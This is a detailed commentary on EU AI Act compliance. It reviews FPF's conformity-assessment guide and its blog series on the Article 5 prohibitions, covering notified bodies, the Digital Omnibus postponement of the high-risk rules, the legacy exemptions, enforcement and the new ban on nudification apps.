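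Nobody outside the firm has to check any of this before the first sale. An authority may ask for the documents later, so their quality matters mostly if something goes wrong. Article 43(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, allows the Commission to extend third-party assessment to recruitment and the other Annex III areas. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to carry out the assessments.

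### The notified-body route for face identification

A second firm sells a system that identifies people in video footage by comparing their faces with a database, and the firm has applied no harmonised standards. The first, second and fourth steps are much the same as for the recruitment tool, although Article 12 is more specific about the logs, which must record when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

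In the third step, the firm must follow Annex VII and apply to a notified body, because the system is biometric and the firm hasn't applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It submits its quality management system and technical documentation for assessment. If both comply, the body issues a certificate, which under Article 44 lasts at most four years for an Annex III system. If the body refuses the certificate because of poor training data, the firm has to retrain the system before applying again. Once it has issued a certificate, the body audits the firm periodically and must approve any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

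The firm still signs the declaration and remains responsible for the system. If it had fully applied harmonised standards, it could have chosen internal control instead. Without such standards, the firm cannot assess a biometric system itself, but it can still assess the recruitment tool, though with more difficulty.

### Other passages that depart from the Act

Some of the guide's other errors appear to be left over from drafts of the Act. The most important concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing spaces. In the 2025 edition, Serban and colleagues write that a system successfully tested in a sandbox benefits from a presumption of conformity, and they repeat this in their key takeaways. In the 2023 edition, Demetzou and Rovilos had correctly presented this as a proposal by the Parliament, limited to the requirements that the authority had assessed in the sandbox. The adopted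 Article 57(7) only requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take the exit report "positively into account", which may speed up an assessment but does not by itself establish conformity. Serban and colleagues paraphrase this rule accurately in the sentence right after their claim about the presumption, but do not address the contradiction.

The Future of Privacy Forum's announcement of the new edition, *FPF and OneTrust publish the Updated Guide on Conformity Assessments*, repeats the claim more cautiously, saying that sandbox systems "may benefit" from a presumption. A start-up that relied on even this wording could leave a sandbox believing that most of its work was done.

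The guide contradicts itself on how systems used by police and migration authorities must be assessed. Serban and colleagues write that certain of these systems must undergo third-party assessment, but their summary table lists both law enforcement and migration under internal assessment. The table is right, since Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics. Police software that evaluates the reliability of evidence therefore goes through internal control, while a face-identification system for the same police force may need third-party assessment. The confusion may come from a narrower rule that applies when a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities needs third-party assessment. In that case, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

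The footnote on that rule cites "Article 63(5) or (6)", a reference to the draft copied unchanged from the 2023 edition. In the adopted Act, the provisions are Article 74(8) and (9). The mistake is small, but a reader who looks up Article 63 of the adopted Act will find rules on simplified compliance for small companies.

The guide also wrongly treats cars, aviation, ships' equipment and railways like toys, lifts and medical devices, whose makers must add the Act's requirements to their existing product assessment. This duty applies only to products in Section A of Annex I. Transport products are in Section B, and Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly all of the Act, although EU transport laws will eventually have to include equivalent requirements. A carmaker following the guide could therefore waste a lot of effort preparing for the wrong procedure.

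### How the standards fell behind

The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 use terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and the Act doesn't say how to measure either. Harmonised standards should turn these terms into methods a company can follow. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Without standards, the provider must work out and defend its own interpretation.

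The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, for standards on the high-risk requirements, quality management, the assessment procedure and the competence of the people who carry it out. It sent a draft request in December 2022 and a formal one in May 2023. In 2023, Demetzou and Rovilos expected the organisations' final report by January 2025. In the second edition, the expected date for draft standards was 30 April 2025, although FPF had already moved it to the end of that year in its governance infographic.

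Even the April date would have left only 15 months before the Annex III duties began, and the Commission still had to assess the drafts and publish the references. Companies would have had to redesign their products and procedures in the time left after that.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November, made the start of the high-risk rules depend on a Commission decision that the missing support was available, in the form of adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines. The rules would then apply to Annex III systems after six months and to Annex I systems after twelve. If the Commission made no decision in time, they would still apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems on 2 August 2028.

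This would have spared companies from complying before they had any guidance, but made planning difficult. The duties for a recruitment tool could have begun at almost any time with six months' notice, and the Commission would have been judging the results of its own standardisation request. The Parliament and the Council rejected the mechanism and made the two fallback dates fixed. This delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the Annex I rules by a year.

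The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the Annex III duties would have started. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but still disagreed over the product laws in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

### The case for delay and the case against

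The legislators explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Standards, guidance, national authorities and national frameworks for conformity assessment were all late. Applying the rules on time would have raised costs more than the legislators thought justified.

The argument is strongest for systems such as face identification. Without standards, the provider needs a notified body, and if member states haven't designated enough of them, the provider may be unable to sell a good system. The argument is weaker for the recruitment tool, which its provider can assess internally with or without standards. It hardly justifies letting employers wait until December 2027 to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved, because that duty needs no technical standard.

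The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor were among the critics, expressing concern in a joint opinion in January 2026 about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so fast. People who apply for jobs, loans or benefits during the delay are still protected by the GDPR and the Act's prohibitions, but not by the checks on data, accuracy and oversight that the high-risk rules would have required.

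Some high-risk systems will remain exempt after the delay ends. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model. The firm in the example could launch its recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

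This probably matters less for software that changes every few weeks than for products with a stable design. But the Act doesn't define a "significant" design change, and providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. The original Act already exempted older systems, and the delay extended that exemption to more of them. A fixed compliance date for all Annex III systems, like the one for public authorities, would have ended the exemption.

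The new dates also don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time, but the rules now start whether or not it does.

### Which parts of the guide are out of date

FPF's announcement of the guide's 2025 edition gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the full high-risk duties, including conformity assessments. A comparison with the Official Journal text shows that this date and several parts of the guide are no longer correct after the amendment.

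| Subject | Guide of April 2025 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Listed with products that follow Article 43(3) | Moved to Section B of Annex I |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems | Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other systems |
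| Technical documentation | The full contents of Annex IV | A simplified form for small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up |
| Help for a company that becomes the new provider | Information, technical access and other assistance | The same, expressly including known limitations, failure modes and access for testing |
| AI literacy | A duty to ensure it | A duty to take measures that support it |

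The change for machinery is the largest. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements for AI into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an industrial robot will then follow that law instead of the Act's procedure, although it can rely on the Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own.

Fewer AI systems built into other products will count as high-risk. In the guide, an AI system is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product that needs third-party assessment. The European Union amended Article 6 to exclude components used solely for purposes like convenience or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only makes a lift more energy-efficient should now be exempt, unlike software that controls the lift's brakes.

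For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, the new Article 43(3) lets notified bodies already approved under the product law assess the AI requirements too, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The article also sets out which procedure applies when a system falls under both annexes, which the guide had left open. For example, a medical device that also recognises emotions follows the procedure for medical devices.

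According to the guide, providers can generally choose their notified body. Under the new Article 75(1e), they lose this choice for certain systems that need third-party assessment, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The provider must apply to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body at the provider's expense.

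## The series on prohibited AI practices

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but left the original bans in Article 5 in place. Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2025. FPF published eight blog posts on Article 5 between February and April 2026, starting with *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The posts rely heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which came out two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

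Article 5(1) originally banned eight practices:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- (b) exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar harm
- (c) social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- (d) predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- (e) building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
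- (f) inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- (g) inferring people's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data
- (h) real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions

According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal had versions of (a), (b), (c) and (h), and lawmakers added the other four during the negotiations. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, which FPF does not mention. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000.

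### What Article 5 covers

FPF begins by pointing out that the Act bans practices rather than technologies. Using face-analysis software to monitor call-centre staff can be illegal, while using the same software to monitor shoppers can be legal, though classed as high-risk. But Article 5 also bans selling a system for a prohibited use, so the distinction does not help a vendor whose product has no other use.

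Article 5 refers to "an AI system" without limiting the type, which implies that the bans cover general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots. The guidelines confirm this, although FPF says they "extend" the bans to such systems. Providers therefore must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or to be used, in a prohibited way. FPF reasonably concludes that the same rule applies to AI agents.

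FPF also found a possible contradiction between the guidelines, which count "in-house development or deployment" as putting a system into service, and Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before that stage. The two can be reconciled, because the Act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use". A bank that builds a scoring tool for itself would put it into service when it first uses it on customers, and the work before that would stay outside the Act. But taken literally, the guidelines' wording also covers the development work, so FPF's request for clarification is fair.

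In the first post, FPF wrongly states that companies may test AI systems in real-world conditions only in regulatory sandboxes. Article 60 allows providers of Annex III systems to test them outside a sandbox if they have an approved testing plan, generally obtain participants' informed consent and keep to a time limit. Article 60 does not lift the bans in Article 5, so the mistake is harmless for prohibited practices. But it could lead the maker of a lawful recruitment tool to waste months waiting for a place in a sandbox it doesn't need.

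### When the GDPR allows what Article 5 bans

Article 2(7) provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. FPF infers that the GDPR takes priority, and asks which law prevails if a prohibited practice meets the GDPR's conditions, for example because it falls under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. The question has practical relevance because data protection authorities have allowed some uses of facial recognition in the past. FPF raises it again in the seventh post, since the GDPR lets companies process sensitive data with explicit consent, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans inferring people's religion from their faces even if they consent.

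The answer is probably simpler than FPF suggests. The GDPR permits such processing but doesn't require it, so a company can comply with both laws by avoiding the practices Article 5 bans. The laws would conflict only if the GDPR required a prohibited practice. FPF comes close to this answer in the seventh post, where it writes that the biometric ban "further limits the possibilities for lawful processing".

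In September 2026, the EDPB took the same approach to the Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. The EDPB says this ban applies even where the platform has valid grounds under the GDPR. The parallel is close because the Digital Services Act also leaves the GDPR unaffected, although the EDPB was not interpreting the AI Act.

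FPF suggested that the EDPB issue guidelines on how the bans and the GDPR fit together. The EDPB and the Commission were already working on joint guidelines on the two laws, but their expected publication date kept moving back. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) expected them in early 2026. In January the EDPB and EDPS promised them for later that year, and in March an EU official expected a draft "in the coming months", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*. In June, Roccia wrote that the final version could follow by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

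The guidelines may not answer FPF's question. In June, the EDPB's legal officer listed their topics as transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, and did not mention the prohibited practices.

### Social scoring

In the third post, FPF sets out three conditions, all of which must be met:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics.
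- The score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The third condition usually determines whether a practice is prohibited, as two insurance examples from the guidelines show. A car insurer can charge people more if their driving data show a higher risk and the increase is proportionate. A life insurer that gets customers' spending data from a bank and uses them to refuse cover may be breaking the law, because those data are irrelevant to eligibility for life insurance.

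Several other examples involve public authorities. A tax office may not select people for inspection based on their social habits or internet connections, and a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example in which the agency uses ethnic origin and skin colour.

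The ban can apply even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a significant enough role. It also covers cases where one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A single rating based on data from one isolated context is not enough to trigger the ban. As an example of assessment over time, the guidelines describe a system of cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp that predicts who might abscond.

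FPF concludes that the Act bans certain kinds of social scoring by both public and private bodies, but leaves ordinary credit scoring, fraud detection and insurance pricing legal if they use relevant data and treat people proportionately. This is right, and it corrects the 2025 primer, which described the ban as limited to governments. The first post mistakenly refers to a "credit scoring prohibition" in Article 5(1)(c). The Act contains no such prohibition and normally classifies credit scoring as high-risk.

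The post is less helpful on what makes two contexts "unrelated". FPF advises looking at the purpose, the relevance of the data, the context in which they were collected and the proportionality of the treatment. These are the right factors to consider, but they don't settle whether a lender may use applicants' postcodes. FPF's main addition to the guidelines is the example of a Dutch tax authority blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful. The court ruling FPF cites on the blacklist was about whether a letter refusing compensation could be challenged, so it has little bearing on scoring.

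### Predicting criminal offences

FPF explains in the fourth post that the ban on crime prediction covers only systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "solely" from profiling, from personality traits and characteristics, or from both. The German regulator gives the example of police software that predicts riots or terrorism from facial features alone.

The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment that is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. One example in the guidelines is software that flags crowd behaviour suggesting that someone is about to commit a crime, with a human meaningfully reviewing the result. Other elements can also take a system outside the ban, but only if they are real, substantial and meaningful, so police can't avoid the ban by adding a token data point to a personality profile.

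The guidelines also exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban. Private firms can fall under the ban when they act for the police or when the law requires them to assess the risk of crime, as with banks that screen customers for money laundering. Systems used only for national security are outside the Act. FPF points out that the guidelines don't explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. This is a serious gap because the same tool could be banned for one purpose and legal for the other.

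In the fourth post, FPF correctly concludes that the Act doesn't outlaw all crime prediction. But it wrongly adds that any system that doesn't meet every condition of the ban "will" be high-risk. The first post's claim was safer, because it covered only "most" of the systems that benefit from an exception. Annex III covers police tools that assess a person's risk of offending, but not software that forecasts burglaries by street without assessing anyone. A police force relying on the fourth post could prepare for duties it doesn't have.

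FPF's best illustration of the risks is OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. FPF doesn't discuss whether the ban would cover such a tool. That would depend on whether probation officers make their own assessment from facts about the offence and use the score only to support it.

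Some critics read the ban more broadly. Wahl (2025) reports on a study of policing and prisons in Europe whose supporters argue that predictive tools violate the Act. Under FPF's reading, this is hard to establish for a whole category of tools, because each case depends on what the officers knew and how they used the prediction.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The sixth post covers the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The practice is banned mainly because its scientific basis is weak, according to the Act's recitals, and because employees and students are in a poor position to refuse it. FPF lists four conditions for the ban to apply: someone must sell or use an AI system, the system must infer emotions, this must happen in a workplace or educational institution, and the purpose must not be medical or related to safety. Under the guidelines, the inference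 must also come from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment, and the Dutch data protection authority includes working from home. A shop may use cameras to detect suspicious customers, but it must ensure that it doesn't track its staff. The ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text. It also doesn't cover systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The medical exception is too narrow to let an employer monitor stress or burnout.

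FPF raises three questions about the limits of the ban.

The first question is whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" mentions both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. FPF therefore thinks intentions seem to be left out, although it later writes that a wide range of them "could fall within" the ban. The Dutch authority includes them. FPF's first reading fits the text better, but the difference may be small in practice. FPF gives the example of software that detects from employees' faces that they want to resign. Such software would probably have to infer that they are dissatisfied first, and inferring that is already illegal.

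FPF also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool. The wording suggests that it does, at least for an employer who switches that function on, because Article 5 bans the "use of AI systems to infer emotions" without requiring that to be the system's main purpose.

The last question is what counts as biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Act's definition omits this condition, and the guidelines use the Act's definition. FPF objects that the Commission appears to have disregarded Recital 14, which says that the term should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR. The Commission has the better argument. A recital can help interpret an article but can't restore a condition that lawmakers left out, and software can classify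 an employee's expression as angry without identifying them. As FPF acknowledges, the GDPR definition would exclude many emotion recognition systems from the ban.

FPF concludes that the ban is consistent with earlier GDPR decisions, especially the Hungarian case about a bank that analysed its customers' and employees' voices. In that case, the authority stressed the employees' subordinate position. But it ordered the bank to change its practices under the GDPR, whereas the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act involves no balancing of interests unless an exception applies.

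### The other bans

The second post covers manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. FPF emphasises that the harm must be significant but need not be intended. Examples include a toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. FPF claims that systems outside these two bans are "highly likely" to be high-risk. That is doubtful, since Annex III doesn't list advertising or recommender systems as such.

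In the fifth post, on scraping facial images, FPF notes that the Act bans creating or expanding a database through untargeted scraping, but doesn't seem to stop police from searching one that already exists. Data protection authorities had already acted against this kind of scraping under the GDPR. Italy and France each fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it more than €30 million in 2024.

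FPF also warned that companies that scrape faces to train image generators may fall outside the ban but must still comply with the GDPR. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) support this. Under them, a company may rely on its legitimate interests only if the scraping is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh those interests.

The seventh post covers biometric categorisation. FPF explains that software said to infer people's race from their voices is illegal, while sorting people by eye colour is not. It is rightly concerned about systems that don't name a sensitive trait but produce much the same result.

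In the eighth post, FPF explains that police may use real-time biometric identification only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each deployment in advance. In emergencies, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. FPF expects practice to vary between countries because each decides which exceptions to adopt.

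### Are they really prohibitions?

FPF considers the exceptions for police identification narrow and writes that the limits on its use are "a feature, not a bug". By contrast, CDT Europe, the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that provisions with exceptions as broad as the Act's are prohibitions at all. AlgorithmWatch (2025), which campaigns on automated decisions, describes the practices covered by the bans as "at least partially" prohibited.

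The critics' case is strongest on policing. A government that adopts all three exceptions can legally use live facial recognition, and a police force can keep a crime prediction tool if an officer makes a proper assessment from the facts. The objection doesn't apply to the ban on face scraping, which has no exception for the police. FPF describes most of the exceptions accurately, but mainly treats them as questions of scope and pays less attention to whether, with those exceptions, the bans would stop the practices that led people to demand bans.

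### Who enforces the bans

FPF describes enforcement as fragmented, both between countries and within them. Under Ireland's February 2026 plans, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission in employment, and the media regulator on some online platform matters. The data protection authority would enforce "certain parts" of the bans, which the draft did not specify. A new AI Office would coordinate them. In France, the data protection authority handles practices (d) to (h), while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection authority handle (a) and (b). FPF doesn't say who handles (c), social scoring, in France.

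A company that sells emotion recognition software to employers in both countries would therefore answer to a labour body in Ireland and a data protection authority in France. FPF expects this to lead to different interpretations. That is likely, but specialised authorities also have an advantage, because a labour inspector may understand pressure on employees better than a general AI regulator.

In February 2026, FPF wrote that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5, and in March it repeated this for social scoring. As of early December, no fine or order under the article is widely known. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, since authorities may investigate without announcing it. At EU level, the Commission's recent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

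### The ban on nudification apps

FPF's list of eight prohibitions is now incomplete. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 5, but FPF noted in the first post that several political groups in the Parliament and several governments wanted to add a ban on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. In the fifth post, FPF reported that the Parliament had reached a political agreement on banning non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

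The ban became law with the amendment and has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. It covers AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. FPF's resource list, last updated in April, includes no post on the ban.

FPF had warned that the new ban would not cover every harmful deepfake, and it still does not. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe is not sexual, so it falls mainly under the Act's labelling rules, unless it meets the demanding test for harmful manipulation. FPF mentions that the Commission must review the list of prohibitions every year, but any further ban would need another amendment by the Parliament and the Council.
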